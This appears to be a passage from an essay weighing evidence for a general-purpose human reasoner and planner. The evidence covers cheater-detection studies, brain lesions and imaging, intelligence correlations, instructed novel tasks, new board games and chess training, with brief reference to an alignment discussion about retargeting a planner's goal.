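Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010), in *Adaptive Specializations, Social Exchange, and the Evolution of Human Intelligence*, varied what a violation would reveal. People looked for violations of exchange rules less when these would be accidents, when the violator would gain nothing, or when the situation made cheating difficult. A mechanism for finding people who intend to cheat predicts this result, while a schema that covers all permission rules does not. Relevance might also predict it, because an accident that benefits nobody is usually less worth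 knowing about.

### Patient R.M.

If one mechanism handles both exchange rules and safety rules, brain damage that impairs reasoning about one should also impair reasoning about the other. Stone, Cosmides and colleagues tested this in *Selective impairment of reasoning about social exchange* (2002) with R.M., a man who had a bicycle accident in 1974, when he was 25.

R.M. had extensive damage on both sides of the brain to the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eyes, and to the front of the temporal lobes. The temporal damage cut off both amygdalas, structures involved in emotion, from their main source of input. He had severe amnesia for events before the accident, but he scored 92 on verbal IQ tests and 102 on non-verbal ones, and he volunteered at a hospital five days a week.

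The researchers gave him 18 problems about social exchange and 23 about precautions. The two sets had the same logical form and almost the same average length, and people without brain damage found them equally hard. Two other patients, R.B. and B.G., had damage that partly overlapped with his.

| | Precaution rules, correct | Exchange rules, correct |
|---|---|---|
| R.M. | 70.0% | 38.9% |
| R.B. | 85.0% | 83.0% |
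| B.G. | 100% | 100% |
| People without brain damage (average) | 71.0% | 69.8% |

R.M. did as well as other people on precautions but much worse on exchanges. Problem difficulty does not seem to explain this, because the problems he failed were not especially the ones others found hard. The size of his injury does not explain it either, since R.B. had lost more tissue. R.M.'s family also said that he did not realise when someone was taking advantage of him.

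This is better evidence for specialisation than the high scores on cheating problems, and it is hard to reconcile with a single permission schema. But it comes from one patient. Stone and colleagues say their case would be much stronger if someone found a patient with the reverse pattern, who could reason about exchanges but not about precautions. They suggest looking among people with damage to brain areas involved in anxiety.

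It is also unclear what R.M. had lost. He had trouble recognising words for mental states, such as "know" and "imagine", and noticing when someone had said something awkward without meaning to. Spotting a cheat requires thinking about what others want and intend, while checking for safety masks mostly does not. R.M. might therefore have lost a general understanding of other minds and kept all his ways of reasoning about rules. This fits a brain-imaging study, *Theory of mind broad and narrow*, in which Ermer, Guerin and colleagues found that reasoning about exchanges engaged areas involved in understanding other minds, while reasoning about precautions did not. Samuels could explain R.M.'s difficulties much as he explained autism, as damage to a store of knowledge about people.

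### The people who solve the abstract version

If people have a mechanism for detecting cheats, they have at least one specialised reasoning mechanism, which would contradict the strict view that a single reasoner handles all subjects. But they could still have a general reasoner, which could use warnings about cheats just as it could use warnings about spoiled food.

A minority of people solve the abstract version, and this also needs explaining. Natural selection can't have prepared anyone to check for vowels with odd numbers on the back, and most of these people had not seen the problem before. Some may have reached the right answer through a chance feature of the wording, but others clearly worked it out.

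In 1998 Keith Stanovich and Richard West compared students' answers with their scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test. Students who solved abstract or factual versions of the card task had higher SAT scores than those who failed. The difference between solvers and non-solvers was much smaller for social rules such as the drinking rule. Stanovich and West suggested that the social versions prompt a quick response that happens to be right, so deliberate reasoning adds little. In the abstract version the quick response, choosing the A and the 2, is wrong, and people need general reasoning ability to resist it and work out a better one.

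This is consistent with a mind that has both specialised and general ways of reasoning. However, the difference may be smaller on social rules simply because those problems are easier. An easy problem separates only the weakest reasoners from the rest, and universities admit few of them. The connection between ability and success on the abstract version is harder to explain away, though a high SAT score may itself depend on several mechanisms.

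Six of the 93 students in Konstanz told Gigerenzer and Hug that they had deliberately applied the standard truth table. They gave the logician's answer on every rule, whether it was about cassava, firewood or pensions, even when they were in the employer's role and this answer led them to overlook employees who might be cheating. So people can apply one procedure to many subjects and ignore the answer that most others find natural. These students had presumably learned the procedure, and Gigerenzer and Hug suspect that the mathematics taught in German schools helped the Konstanz group as a whole do better than the Harvard students.

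A truth table, however, can test a conditional about any topic but cannot plan a party or find beds for 13 people. The selection task also requires little planning, because the experimenter supplies the goal, the rule and all four options. The six students meet at most the first of the four requirements for a general-purpose reasoner, that one mechanism is shared across topics, and they meet it only if their procedure ran on the same mechanism each time.

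## Evidence for a shared resource in test scores, lesions and brain imaging

If one mechanism does all of a person's reasoning, people who have a good one should reason well about every subject. Damage to it should impair every kind of reasoning, and it should be active whatever the problem is about. Researchers have found some evidence of each of these patterns. But the same results could appear if many separate mechanisms relied on one shared resource, such as working memory, which holds a small amount of information in mind while a person uses it.

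### Good at one test, good at others

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look as different as defining words and picturing a shape after it has been rotated. Psychologists call this the positive manifold and measure it with correlations. A correlation is 1 when scores on one test perfectly predict scores on another, and 0 when they don't predict them at all.

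Psychologists often summarise the scores with a general factor, or *g*. In its simplest form, *g* is the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between people. According to figures cited in *Person-Centered Study of Cognitive Ability Dimensions Using Latent Profile Analysis*, *g* accounts for 41 to 64 per cent of that variation. For ten tests that all correlate equally with one another, these percentages imply correlations of about 0.34 to 0.6.

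The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the positive manifold as evidence against massive modularity, citing Rabaglia, Marcus and Lane (2011). If people had a separate module for each subject, someone with a good module for words would be no more likely to have a good one for shapes. Strong correlations between scores therefore suggest that the tests depend on something in common. But modules may share parts, as the encyclopedia notes and Carruthers allows. Rabaglia and her colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a meta-analysis and computer simulations. They attributed most of the positive manifold to overlap between the brain areas that different tasks use, and thought this overlap might reconcile the correlations with some form of modularity.

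General factors also appear in areas where nobody would infer a single mechanism. *Person-Centered Study* lists personality, job satisfaction and physical ability among these areas. People who run well may also tend to lift and throw well, but no single organ produces athletic ability. Running and lifting both use the heart, lungs and muscles, and illness or lack of exercise impairs both. Poor nutrition in childhood could likewise affect every part of the brain, so how well one module works might correlate with how well another does, even if they share no parts.

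### A hundred components

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that test scores can correlate strongly without a general ability behind them. Suppose a mind has 100 components, and how well one works doesn't predict how well the others work. Each test uses 60 components chosen at random, and a person's score is the sum of how well those 60 work. Two tests will share about 60 × 60 / 100 = 36 components, so their scores will correlate at about 36/60 = 0.6.

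With ten such tests, *g* would account for about 64 per cent of the variation, at the top of the range for real tests. Yet any given component has a 0.6<sup>10</sup> (about 0.6 per cent) chance of contributing to all ten. It is more likely than not that no component contributes to every test, in which case there is no single mechanism behind *g*.

Most components in the example work on several kinds of test, so it does not fit a mind with a wholly separate module for each subject either. It supports a weak form of the first requirement for a general-purpose reasoner, that one mechanism is shared across subjects. The support is weak because no single component handles all the tests alone.

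Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed a more structured version, process overlap theory, in 2016. Some mental processes serve one kind of material, such as words or shapes, while executive processes, which control attention and hold information in mind, contribute to tests of nearly every kind. In this theory, being very good with words cannot fully make up for weak executive processes. Suppose a man has a 50 per cent chance of keeping track of all the steps in a word puzzle and, if he does, a 90 per cent chance of handling the words correctly. He will solve 0.5 × 0.9 = 45 per cent of such puzzles, and a perfect vocabulary would raise this only to 50. The same limit applies to shape puzzles with as many steps, so he will tend to score low on both kinds, although no single process produces either score. Kovacs and Conway regard *g* as a summary of the scores rather than something in the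 head that causes them.

The theory that Han van der Maas and colleagues published in 2006 needs no shared components at all. They called it mutualism, because abilities help one another to grow. A child with a larger vocabulary learns more from a teacher's explanation of fractions, for example, and a child who is good at fractions may pick up more of the words that go with them. In a simple version, two abilities would reach the levels K and L if they grew alone, and K and L are unrelated across people. Each ability also gains a third of the other's final level, so the final levels x and y are

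x = K + y/3 and y = L + x/3.

Solving these gives x = (9K + 3L)/8 and y = (3K + 9L)/8. K matters three times as much as L for the first ability, and the reverse is true for the second. If K and L vary equally, the two abilities correlate at (3 × 1 + 1 × 3)/(3<sup>2</sup> + 1<sup>2</sup>) = 0.6. By adulthood the two abilities could use entirely separate mechanisms and still correlate as strongly as if they shared most of their parts.

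Correlations that change from one generation to the next would fit theories like this, in which experience matters, better than a theory in which *g* is one fixed mechanism. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* compares the possible change to what happens when a decathlete specialises in one event and their results in it then predict their results in the others less well. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* found that correlations between six parts of an Austrian intelligence test appeared to weaken between 2005 and 2018 while scores rose. This is only weak evidence of a change, because the decline in correlations was not statistically significant.

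A correlation of 0.6 could therefore come from one mechanism, from many overlapping ones, or from separate ones that developed together. Test scores alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, but brain imaging can at least show whether different tasks activate the same brain regions.

### The multiple-demand network

The neuroscientist John Duncan called a set of brain regions "multiple-demand" because they become more active during difficult tasks of many kinds. They lie on the outer and inner surfaces of the frontal lobes, in the insula (a fold of cortex beneath the frontal and temporal lobes), and along a groove in the parietal lobes, towards the top and back of the head.

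Early evidence for the network came mostly from averaging many people's brain scans, which can make separate regions appear to overlap. Suppose arithmetic and memory use two neighbouring patches in everyone, but the patches lie in slightly different places from person to person. The average would blur them into one region that seemed to do both.

Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2013), in *Broad domain generality in focal regions of frontal and parietal cortex*, avoided this by looking for overlap within each person's brain. They scanned 40 adults reading sentences or strings of made-up words, such as "drello" and "smop". After each sentence or string, the participants said whether a particular item had appeared in it. The made-up words were harder, and the researchers marked the places in each brain that were more active for them than for the sentences. They then measured the same places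 during six other tasks. Between 13 and 16 of the participants did each task.

Each task had an easy and a hard version. Participants added small or larger numbers, remembered four or eight locations in a grid, or remembered four or eight digits. In two tasks they picked out the odd item in a row of three while ignoring its position. In the last, the Stroop task, they named the colour of printed words, which is hard when the word "blue" is printed in green.

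The researchers examined 18 regions, nine on each side of the brain. Most were more active in the hard version of at least six of the seven tasks. Neighbouring language areas and comparison areas at the front of the temporal lobes responded weakly or not at all. The overlap is therefore not an effect of averaging, and it does not occur all over the brain.

Assem, Glasser and colleagues (2020), in *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex*, mapped the network more precisely in 449 people. They divided each half of the cortex into 180 areas, and compared a harder with an easier activity in three ways:

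- deciding whether each picture matched the one shown two pictures earlier, compared with watching for one particular picture
- deciding whether two pairs of shapes differed in the same respect, compared with a simpler matching task
- doing spoken arithmetic, compared with listening to stories.

Twenty-seven areas in each half of the brain were more active in all three comparisons, and ten of these formed a core with the strongest responses. All the tasks used the whole network, but in different proportions. Some areas responded more to arithmetic, others to memory or shapes. The pattern of responses to one task across the 27 areas was almost identical in two separate groups of people, with a correlation above 0.98, but the patterns for different tasks correlated at only about 0.5 to 0.6.

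These two studies provide good evidence that reasoning about different subjects uses the same brain regions, which is relevant to the first requirement. They also give some support to the second, that the mechanism accepts a broad class of problems, since the tasks involved words, numbers, shapes, pictures and locations. They provide little evidence about planning, because the experimenters told participants what to do and how to do it, so nobody had to work out how to reach a goal. The hard versions mostly gave participants more to remember, compare or ignore.

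### When these regions are damaged

A region can be active during a task without being necessary for it, so neuroscientists also study people with brain damage. Much of this work concerns fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on prior knowledge. The usual tests are puzzles, such as choosing the shape that completes a pattern.

Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues, in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, studied 80 patients with damage confined to one part of the brain. They estimated how well each patient would have scored on two sets of puzzles before the injury, using the patient's age and a reading test that brain damage tends to affect less. They then measured how much of the damage fell in the multiple-demand network. Because the network's position varies from person to person, they weighted each damaged spot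 by the share of 63 healthy people whose scans showed the network there. They did the same for the language areas with scans of 220 people.

Patients with more damage to the multiple-demand network had lost more fluid intelligence (r = −0.304), while damage to the language areas made no detectable difference (r = 0.043). Patients also had a minute to list words beginning with a given letter. After the researchers adjusted for fluid intelligence, damage to the language areas predicted shorter lists (r = −0.275), but damage to the multiple-demand network did not.

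*Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage*, an earlier analysis of the same 80 patients, found that damage inside the regions known from imaging predicted the loss, while damage outside them did not. Together the two analyses are reasonable evidence that the network helps to cause good performance. The effect is modest, since a correlation of −0.304 means that damage to the network accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in patients' losses. The researchers also excluded anyone with obvious aphasia, so the sample contains few people with the most severe language impairments.

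Mole, Ruffle and colleagues (2025), in *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning*, tested a larger group, 247 patients with damage on one side of the brain, and identified a smaller critical area. Patients took an analogy test, in which they chose the set of coloured numbers that followed the same rule as another set, and a deduction test, in which they judged whether a conclusion followed from two statements. In some deduction questions, the statements left open whether the conclusion was true. For example, if Anna is taller than both Ben and Carl, Ben may or may not be taller than Carl, so the conclusion that he is taller does not follow.

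| Average correct | Analogies | Deduction, all questions | Deduction, no definite answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without brain damage | 79.4% | 82.8% | 76.1% |
| Damage towards the back of the brain | 77.4% | 79.4% | 70.6% |
| Left frontal damage | 73.2% | 75.9% | 65.6% |
| Right frontal damage | 63.2% | 68.4% | 48.4% |

Patients with right frontal damage did worst on all three measures, and on questions with no definite answer they did about as well as someone guessing. The difference between left and right frontal patients was statistically significant for analogies and for these questions, but not for deduction as a whole. Mole and colleagues mapped the damage linked to poor performance and found similar right frontal areas for analogies, deduction and a standard test of fluid intelligence, with almost no contribution from the back of the brain. Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues had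 already reached this conclusion about the standard test in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (2022), but 116 of the 181 patients who took the test in the newer study came from the older one.

The two groups of researchers disagree about the left side of the brain and about whether the parietal lobes are necessary, but they agree that very different puzzles depend on some of the same tissue. This agreement supports the first requirement better than imaging can, because it concerns the tissue people need for reasoning, not just the tissue that is active during it.

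The lesion results also show differences between some tasks that activate the same network in imaging studies. The Stroop task activated the same network as arithmetic and remembering locations, but in Mole and colleagues' patients, Stroop performance suffered most after left frontal damage and fluid intelligence suffered most after right frontal damage. Stroop involves saying words aloud, which may explain part of the difference, but the network probably still contains parts that have different functions.

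### Testing Fodor's prediction

Fodor predicted that researchers would find no stable neural architecture for thought, because a system that might need any fact at any time gains nothing from fixed connections. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he expected "neural equipotentiality", meaning that no part of the neural tissue would suit a given job better than any other. He concluded that there was "not much to be expected in the way of a neuropsychology of thought".

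If he were right, the effect of damage to the brain's thinking areas should depend on its size and not its position. In the patients that Mole and colleagues tested, the position of the damage mattered a good deal, but its size had no significant relation to scores on any of the reasoning tests. The multiple-demand network is also in much the same places in different people. Assem and colleagues repeated their analysis in two separate groups of 210 people and found 24 of the 27 areas in one group and 25 in the other, with no new areas in either.

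The large areas of cortex outside perception and language also vary in how specialised they are. *Functional Specialization and Flexibility in Human Association Cortex* (Yeo, Krienen and colleagues, 2015) analysed 10,449 imaging experiments and found that zones within these areas ranged from highly specialised to highly flexible. Fodor's prediction was therefore wrong about these areas as a whole.

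Fedorenko and colleagues cite recordings from monkeys in which single neurons in the frontal and parietal lobes change what they respond to when the task changes. What these regions represent therefore varies from moment to moment, which is close to the flexibility Fodor had in mind. He was wrong to think that such flexibility ruled out a fixed location. The failure of his prediction does not show that thinking is encapsulated, because a region with a fixed location could still receive information about any subject.

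A stable network fits a single planner, but it fits several reasoning systems, each with its own place in the brain, just as well.

### Several systems for reasoning

Vinod Goel, a cognitive neuroscientist, concluded in a 2007 review that the brain has no single system even for deduction, and that it uses different parts depending, for example, on whether the subject is familiar and whether the conclusion conflicts with the person's beliefs. In one study he and his colleagues compared nine patients with left frontal damage, nine with right frontal damage and 22 healthy people. The left frontal patients did worse on problems with a definite answer, and the right frontal patients did worse on problems without one.

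Mole and colleagues point out that more than two-thirds of Goel's patients had penetrating head injuries, which often cause wider damage that scans miss. Their own larger study confirmed only his finding that right frontal damage did more harm than left frontal damage on questions with no definite answer. The two groups did not differ significantly on questions with a definite answer. Based on imaging, Prado and colleagues propose that different brain areas handle arguments about categories ("all As are Bs"), conditionals ("if A, then B") and relations ("A is to the left of B"). Mole and colleagues found no sign that the parietal area assigned to relations is necessary for them.

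More recent imaging divides reasoning differently. In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) scanned people doing two kinds of logic problem. In the induction problems, participants saw a list of numbers change (for example, 5, 7 became 7, 5, 7) and had to discover the rule. In the deduction problems, they judged arguments, the easier of which used modus ponens, where one reasons forwards from "if" to "then". The harder arguments had the form "If the block is large, it is not yellow. The block is yellow. Therefore, it is not large."

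Discovering a rule engaged the multiple-demand network more than applying a known one did. Harder deductions produced extra activity in other areas. The McGovern Institute, the MIT centre that reported the work, called this a surprise because many scientists had expected the network to be important for logic in general. The comparison covers only the extra activity that harder deductions produce, so the network might still do something that easy and hard deductions need equally, but it does not respond to every increase in difficulty.

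Another imaging study, *A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning*, describes frontal areas, separate from the multiple-demand network, that respond during deduction, induction, pattern puzzles, and multiplication and division. If the result holds up, these areas are a better candidate for a shared reasoner than the multiple-demand network, because they seem to respond to reasoning rather than to difficulty in general. The study suggests that they may be an adaptation found only in humans. If so, they would be a module in Barrett and Kurzban's sense, even though they handle both logic and arithmetic.

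The same study separates these areas from the networks for physical and social reasoning. Kean, Fung and colleagues have also scanned people reasoning about the physical world, confirming that a set of frontal and parietal areas responds strongly and finding another such area in the left frontal lobe. Predicting that a cup will fall off a table and predicting that a friend will order tea therefore seem to depend partly on different brain areas. This is evidence against a single mechanism that does all the reasoning in both cases, and it fits the case of R.M., who reasoned badly about social exchanges but normally about precautions. Imaging has not yet ruled out Samuels's library model, though, because retrieving stored knowledge and reasoning with it would both show up as activity.

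### The same place, different work

Two tasks that activate the same spot may not use the same mechanism. The smallest unit in a typical scan is a few millimetres across and contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. *Flexible encoding of multiple task dimensions in human cerebral cortex* points out that a region could look general because it contains several groups of neurons, each specialised for something different.

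Some results fit this possibility. Jackson, Rich and colleagues (2025), in *Domain general frontoparietal regions show modality-dependent coding of auditory and visual rules*, found that activity in these supposedly general regions represented a rule differently depending on whether it applied to sounds or to images. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2024), in *Deduction and Induction Dissociate in the Human Brain*, report that discovering rules and doing a demanding memory task both engage the multiple-demand network, but produce different fine-grained patterns of activity in it. Neither result is decisive, because a single mechanism would also be in different states when working on different problems, just as a calculator's memory holds different digits for different sums.

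Even if different kinds of reasoning use the same neurons, those neurons may be a resource that separate systems share rather than a general-purpose reasoner. Suppose an architect and an accountant share a desk, which does neither person's job. Both work faster if the desk is large and slower if someone saws off one end, and it is covered in papers whichever of them is working. Test scores, lesions and brain imaging could likewise show that mental systems share a resource without showing that the resource itself reasons.

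Attention and working memory could be like the desk. Suppose one module plans journeys, another predicts what people will do, and both keep their intermediate results in the multiple-demand network. People with a better network would score higher on tests of both abilities, damage to the network would impair both, and it would be active during both kinds of task. Studies of test scores, lesions and brain scans have found all three patterns. Yet in this hypothetical mind, the shared network meets the first requirement but not the fourth, that the mechanism does much of the planning itself.

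Assem and colleagues propose that the network also selects the parts of a mental operation from many brain systems and puts them together in the right relations, so that simple steps combine to achieve a goal. That would be a large part of planning. Their reasons include the disorganised behaviour that can follow damage to frontal and parietal cortex, and other studies in which activity in the network reflected a person's current goals, rules and actions. Those studies also bear on the third requirement, a changeable goal, but a region that held the goal while other mechanisms worked towards it would show the same activity. Assem and colleagues' own measurements of connections are ambiguous too. While people rested, activity in the core areas rose and fell together, but on average it was almost uncorrelated with activity in the cortex outside the network.

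Mole and colleagues suggest that the right frontal deficits arise because the hardest questions in both tests require people to keep several new relations in mind at once. They also mention preliminary evidence that a left frontal network supports "task setting", the ability to put together a mental programme for guiding action, which people need for calculations with several stages. Task setting sounds more like planning than anything in the two reasoning tests. To check whether it is, researchers could look for patients who can still hold several new facts in mind but can no longer work out what to do first, and test whether they have the same trouble with a calculation, a journey and a dinner party.

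## Can human reasoning be pointed at any goal?

The modularity debate is mostly about which subjects a mechanism can handle and what information it can use. Answering those questions doesn't settle whether the mechanism can take on a new goal, which is the third requirement for a general-purpose reasoner. In his 2022 exchange with Wentworth, Rohin Shah asked whether researchers who could read and edit an adult's brain in detail could easily retarget the person's search towards a goal the researchers had chosen. He expected that they could not do so easily.

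Wentworth expected that human reasoning could be retargeted, "although the result would be something quite different from a human". His evidence was that people routinely give one another new tasks and work out how to do the ones they receive. But he admitted that most people rarely use their search process. They "mostly just operate out of cache", reusing stored solutions, and if pressed, they are unsure what to point the search at. If he is right, most everyday behavior is not evidence for a retargetable planner, and the useful evidence comes from unfamiliar tasks.

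Shah was doubtful because he expected trained systems in general to be closely tuned to the domains they learned in, with search playing a small part. Another participant in the discussion gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with specialised rules for judging which positions are likely to win. If a programmer set it to collect as many pawns as possible, the search could still run, but those rules and its stored endgames would be little help. A system can therefore be given a new goal and still pursue it badly.

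### Subgoals and outermost goals

Wentworth describes a planner that runs its search on subgoals. The planner's outermost goal is the one it does not pursue for the sake of any other goal.

An instruction normally changes only a subgoal. Suppose a man agrees to ship some books by Christmas because a colleague asks him to. He will drop the job if his daughter falls ill, and he will refuse if he learns that the recipient plans to burn the books. He already had other goals, and he agreed to ship the books because doing so suited them. If someone had made shipping the books his ultimate goal, he would look after his daughter only if that helped him ship them.

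Shah pointed out that some part of a person must decide where to aim the search, and asked whether Wentworth meant to remove that part. Wentworth answered that he wanted to retarget only the "outermost call" and let the search set its own subgoals. Shah accepted that a trained system could plausibly work like this, but still expected problems in the human case.

People's ability to follow instructions does not settle this disagreement. Nobody has edited a person's outermost goal, and people may not have one. If evolution gave us many separate sources of desire, such as hunger, affection and fear of disgrace, they might take turns supplying goals to a planner, with none controlling the rest. There would then be no single outermost goal to change, and Shah would be right about adults. The planner could still work towards whatever goal it received, which is enough to meet the third requirement.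 Experiments on following instructions can therefore test that requirement, but they can't show that anyone could retarget a whole person.

### Sixty new tasks

People can often do a simple task correctly as soon as someone explains it, whereas a macaque may need weeks or months of training to learn a task such as responding when two pictures in a row match.

Cole, Etzel and colleagues (2011), in *Rapid transfer of abstract rules to novel contexts*, studied this ability with 64 small tasks. Each task combined three rules: a question to ask about two words, a way of combining the answers, and a finger to respond with. There were four rules of each kind, giving 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. In one task, participants decided whether each word named something sweet, then pressed with the left index finger if the answer was the same for both words and the left middle finger if it differed. For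 "grape" and "apple" the answers match, so the index finger is correct.

Fourteen adults practised four of the tasks for two hours, and each of the twelve rules appeared in exactly one of the four. Within a week they did these tasks again in a brain scanner, mixed with the 60 combinations they had never tried. They were right 92 per cent of the time on the new tasks and 93 per cent on the practised ones. Guessing between the two fingers would have been right 50 per cent of the time.

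The 92 per cent covers three trials of each new task, not just the first. Cole and colleagues looked at first attempts in a separate group of 28 people, who had less time to prepare and respond. Near the start of training, when the rules were still unfamiliar, these people got 58 per cent of first attempts right, little better than guessing. After practising the rules, they got 71 per cent of first attempts at new combinations right.

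The brain scans also suggest that people reuse parts. Cole and colleagues trained a computer program to recognise, from activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex (the outer side of the frontal lobes), which of the four rules for combining answers a person was using. When trained only on practised tasks, the program identified the rule in new tasks 31 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. When trained and tested on new tasks, it was right 35 per cent of the time. The effect is small but statistically reliable, and it implies that a rule such as "same" produces partly similar patterns of activity in new and familiar tasks.

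In *Neural representation of newly instructed rule identities during early implementation trials*, Ruge, Schäfer and colleagues (2019) taught people new, arbitrary rules such as "for coffee, press red button". They detected activity patterns specific to individual rules in the lower part of the lateral prefrontal cortex from the first time people applied the rules.

In the 1960s the neuropsychologists Brenda Milner and Alexander Luria described patients with lateral prefrontal damage who seemed to understand and remember what they had to do, yet could not do it. Something in or near this region evidently helps turn a stated goal into behaviour. These cases are better evidence for the third requirement than the scans alone.

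None of these experiments required much planning. The instruction to press a finger if both answers match gives the whole procedure, while "find housing for 13 people" gives only the goal. A person could be very good at carrying out new procedures but poor at inventing them.

*The task novelty paradox*, a review of this research, describes how a new instruction can also trigger the planned action in the wrong context. For example, someone who has just learned to press a key for the letter X may start to press it when an X appears in a different task. The review calls this a "prepared reflex". A planner that checked its current goal before every action should not make this mistake. The instruction seems to set up a temporary device, rather like a small module, that links one kind of input to one response.

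### Parts that monkeys reuse

Recordings from individual neurons give a closer view than scans of what two tasks share. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, made such recordings in two monkeys that had learned three related tasks. In each task, a monkey saw a coloured shape and answered by looking towards one of four targets:

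- In the shape task, it judged the shape and looked to the upper left or lower right.
- In the colour task, it judged the colour and looked to the upper right or lower left.
- In the mixed task, it judged the colour, as in the colour task, but looked to the upper left or lower right, as in the shape task.

A program trained to identify the colour category from prefrontal activity during the colour task could also identify it during the mixed task. A program trained to identify the response direction in the shape task worked in the mixed task too. During the mixed task, the shared colour pattern appeared first, and the shared response pattern followed about 60 milliseconds later. On individual trials, the strength of the colour pattern predicted the response pattern that followed. The monkeys therefore appeared to do the mixed task by combining part of the colour task with part of the shape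 task.

The monkeys had to infer from their rewards when the task had changed. As they worked out that the mixed task had replaced the shape task, the colour pattern grew stronger and the shape pattern grew weaker. Tafazoli and colleagues suggest that the brain's representation of the current task acts as a control input that selects which parts to use.

This kind of control input is changeable, as the third requirement demands, but it could belong to a system that only switches between tasks and does no planning. The monkeys also had months of training and only three tasks to choose from, so they were rediscovering a known task rather than working out a new one. Tafazoli and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether shared parts help in learning new tasks. In the parietal cortex and the other areas they recorded from, the colour patterns were more specific to each task,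 so reuse may be particular to the prefrontal cortex.

*Cognitive Control*, a recent review, treats the human and monkey results together as evidence that brains build tasks from reusable parts. The human results also show that people can do this within seconds, from a description of the task.

### Games nobody has played

New games test planning more directly than instructed tasks, because the rules specify what counts as winning but not how to win. In *People use fast, goal-directed simulation to reason about novel games*, Zhang, Collins and colleagues (2024) asked people to think about simple board games for about a minute each, then judge how fair and fun they would be. A model that simulated a few partial games and looked hardly any moves ahead could match these judgments.

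*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended this to 121 games and more than 1,000 people. Players take turns placing pieces on a grid, usually trying to get a certain number in a row. The games vary in board size and shape, the number of pieces a player may place in a turn, and the winning condition. In some, whoever completes a row loses.

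Their model of a beginner chooses a move in three steps:

1. It imagines the board just after each possible move, and looks no further ahead.
2. It scores each board by how far the move advances the player's own goal and how far it blocks the opponent's.
3. It picks a move at random, with better scores making a move more likely.

The model judges whether a game is fair by playing about six simulated games against itself and counting who wins. Its estimates accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in people's average judgments across the games. Those judgments contain some noise, so no model could be expected to account for much more than 82 per cent. A model that searched about five moves ahead and had more sophisticated rules for judging positions accounted for 65 per cent, and one that moved at random accounted for 47. The fit also got worse when the researchers removed the first model's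 goals.

This is the best behavioural evidence so far for a planner with a changeable goal. The beginner model gets its goal from the rules of the game, so the same procedure can play to complete a row or to avoid completing one. It also does the planning itself, although not very deeply. People's judgments were sensible, since they accounted for 62 per cent of the variation in the correct values for the 78 games where the researchers could calculate them.

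The model also fits a suggestion by Nathan Helm-Burger in a comment on *What's General-Purpose Search*. He proposed testing how general a problem-solver is by seeing whether it can produce new rules of thumb for a new task or only reuse the few it already has. Players who can score a move as soon as they have read the rules seem to be producing a new rule of thumb, unless they are adapting one from noughts and crosses.

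The evidence is narrow because all 121 games involve placing pieces on a grid, and most people have played something similar. A mechanism specialised for spatial games or for contests could do everything the model does and still be no use for planning a dinner party. The model describes a procedure whose output resembles people's judgments, so even a perfect fit would not show how many mechanisms produce those judgments.

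People can plan more than one move ahead. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* used puzzles in which people traced a path through a grid on their phones, collecting gems without passing through the same point twice. Heading for the nearest gem each time was enough in some puzzles, but in others it led to a dead end, and players had to plan up to eight gems ahead. The study's main conclusion is that people adjust how far ahead they plan to suit the problem. A single planner could do this by searching longer, but the puzzles again cover only one kind of problem.

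The model that searches five moves ahead is based on earlier work on experienced players of a single four-in-a-row game. With practice, these players search more deeply and judge positions better. Their extra skill might help them with other problems if it lies in the search itself, but it should not if it lies in knowing that particular game.

### What chess lessons leave unchanged

Psychologists distinguish near transfer, in which a skill carries over to a closely related task, from far transfer, in which it carries over to a loosely related one. Learning to cook one pasta sauce makes it easier to cook another, which is near transfer. If learning Latin made people better at mathematics, that would be far transfer.

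Chess seems likely to produce far transfer because players constantly plan ahead and set themselves subgoals. Chess players also score about half a standard deviation higher than non-players on tests of cognitive ability, but this may be because intelligent people are more likely to take up chess. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet (2017) therefore combined the results of experiments that taught children chess or music, or trained their working memory, and then tested their thinking and schoolwork. The chess analysis covered 24 studies, with 2,788 pupils who learned chess and 2,433 who did not, according to *Your move*, a later paper on chess and mathematics.

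Many of these experiments compared trained children with children who did nothing special, so the trained group might have improved because the activity was new and exciting or because they expected to improve. Better experiments gave the comparison group another activity. The table shows the average benefit in standard deviations.

| Training | All experiments | Comparison group had another activity |
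|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.05 |

A benefit of 0.34 would move an average child from the 50th percentile of the class to about the 63rd, and a benefit of 0.05 would move the child to the 52nd. Neither the music nor the working-memory figure in the last column differs reliably from zero. Working-memory training did help with other memory tasks, by about 0.44 even in the better experiments. A later review, *Cognitive Training* (Gobet and Sala, 2022), concluded that far transfer has no overall effect, with little or no real difference between kinds of training.

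Sala and Gobet attribute this to what experts learn. A strong chess player knows tens of thousands of meaningful arrangements of pieces, which are useless outside chess. Their explanation fits an old theory that skills transfer between two tasks to the extent that the tasks share elements.

These results count against the view that chess exercises a general planner and that exercise improves it. Someone could give up either assumption and still believe in a general planner.

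One reply is that the planner may already be as good as it will get. A ten-year-old has spent years working out how to get biscuits, avoid bedtime and win arguments, so a term of chess adds little practice. This is possible, but it makes the general planner hard to test this way, because we would expect chess not to help with arithmetic whether the planner cannot improve or does not exist.

A better reply is that practice mostly adds specialised rules of thumb, which the planner then uses. This fits Wentworth's view that such rules depend more on the environment than on the goal. Researchers could test this reply by giving chess masters a strange new goal on a chessboard, such as losing all their pieces as fast as possible, or getting a knight to a certain corner without leaving any piece open to capture. The masters should do well if the reply is right, but lose much of their advantage over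 beginners if their knowledge, like Stockfish's, helps only with winning.

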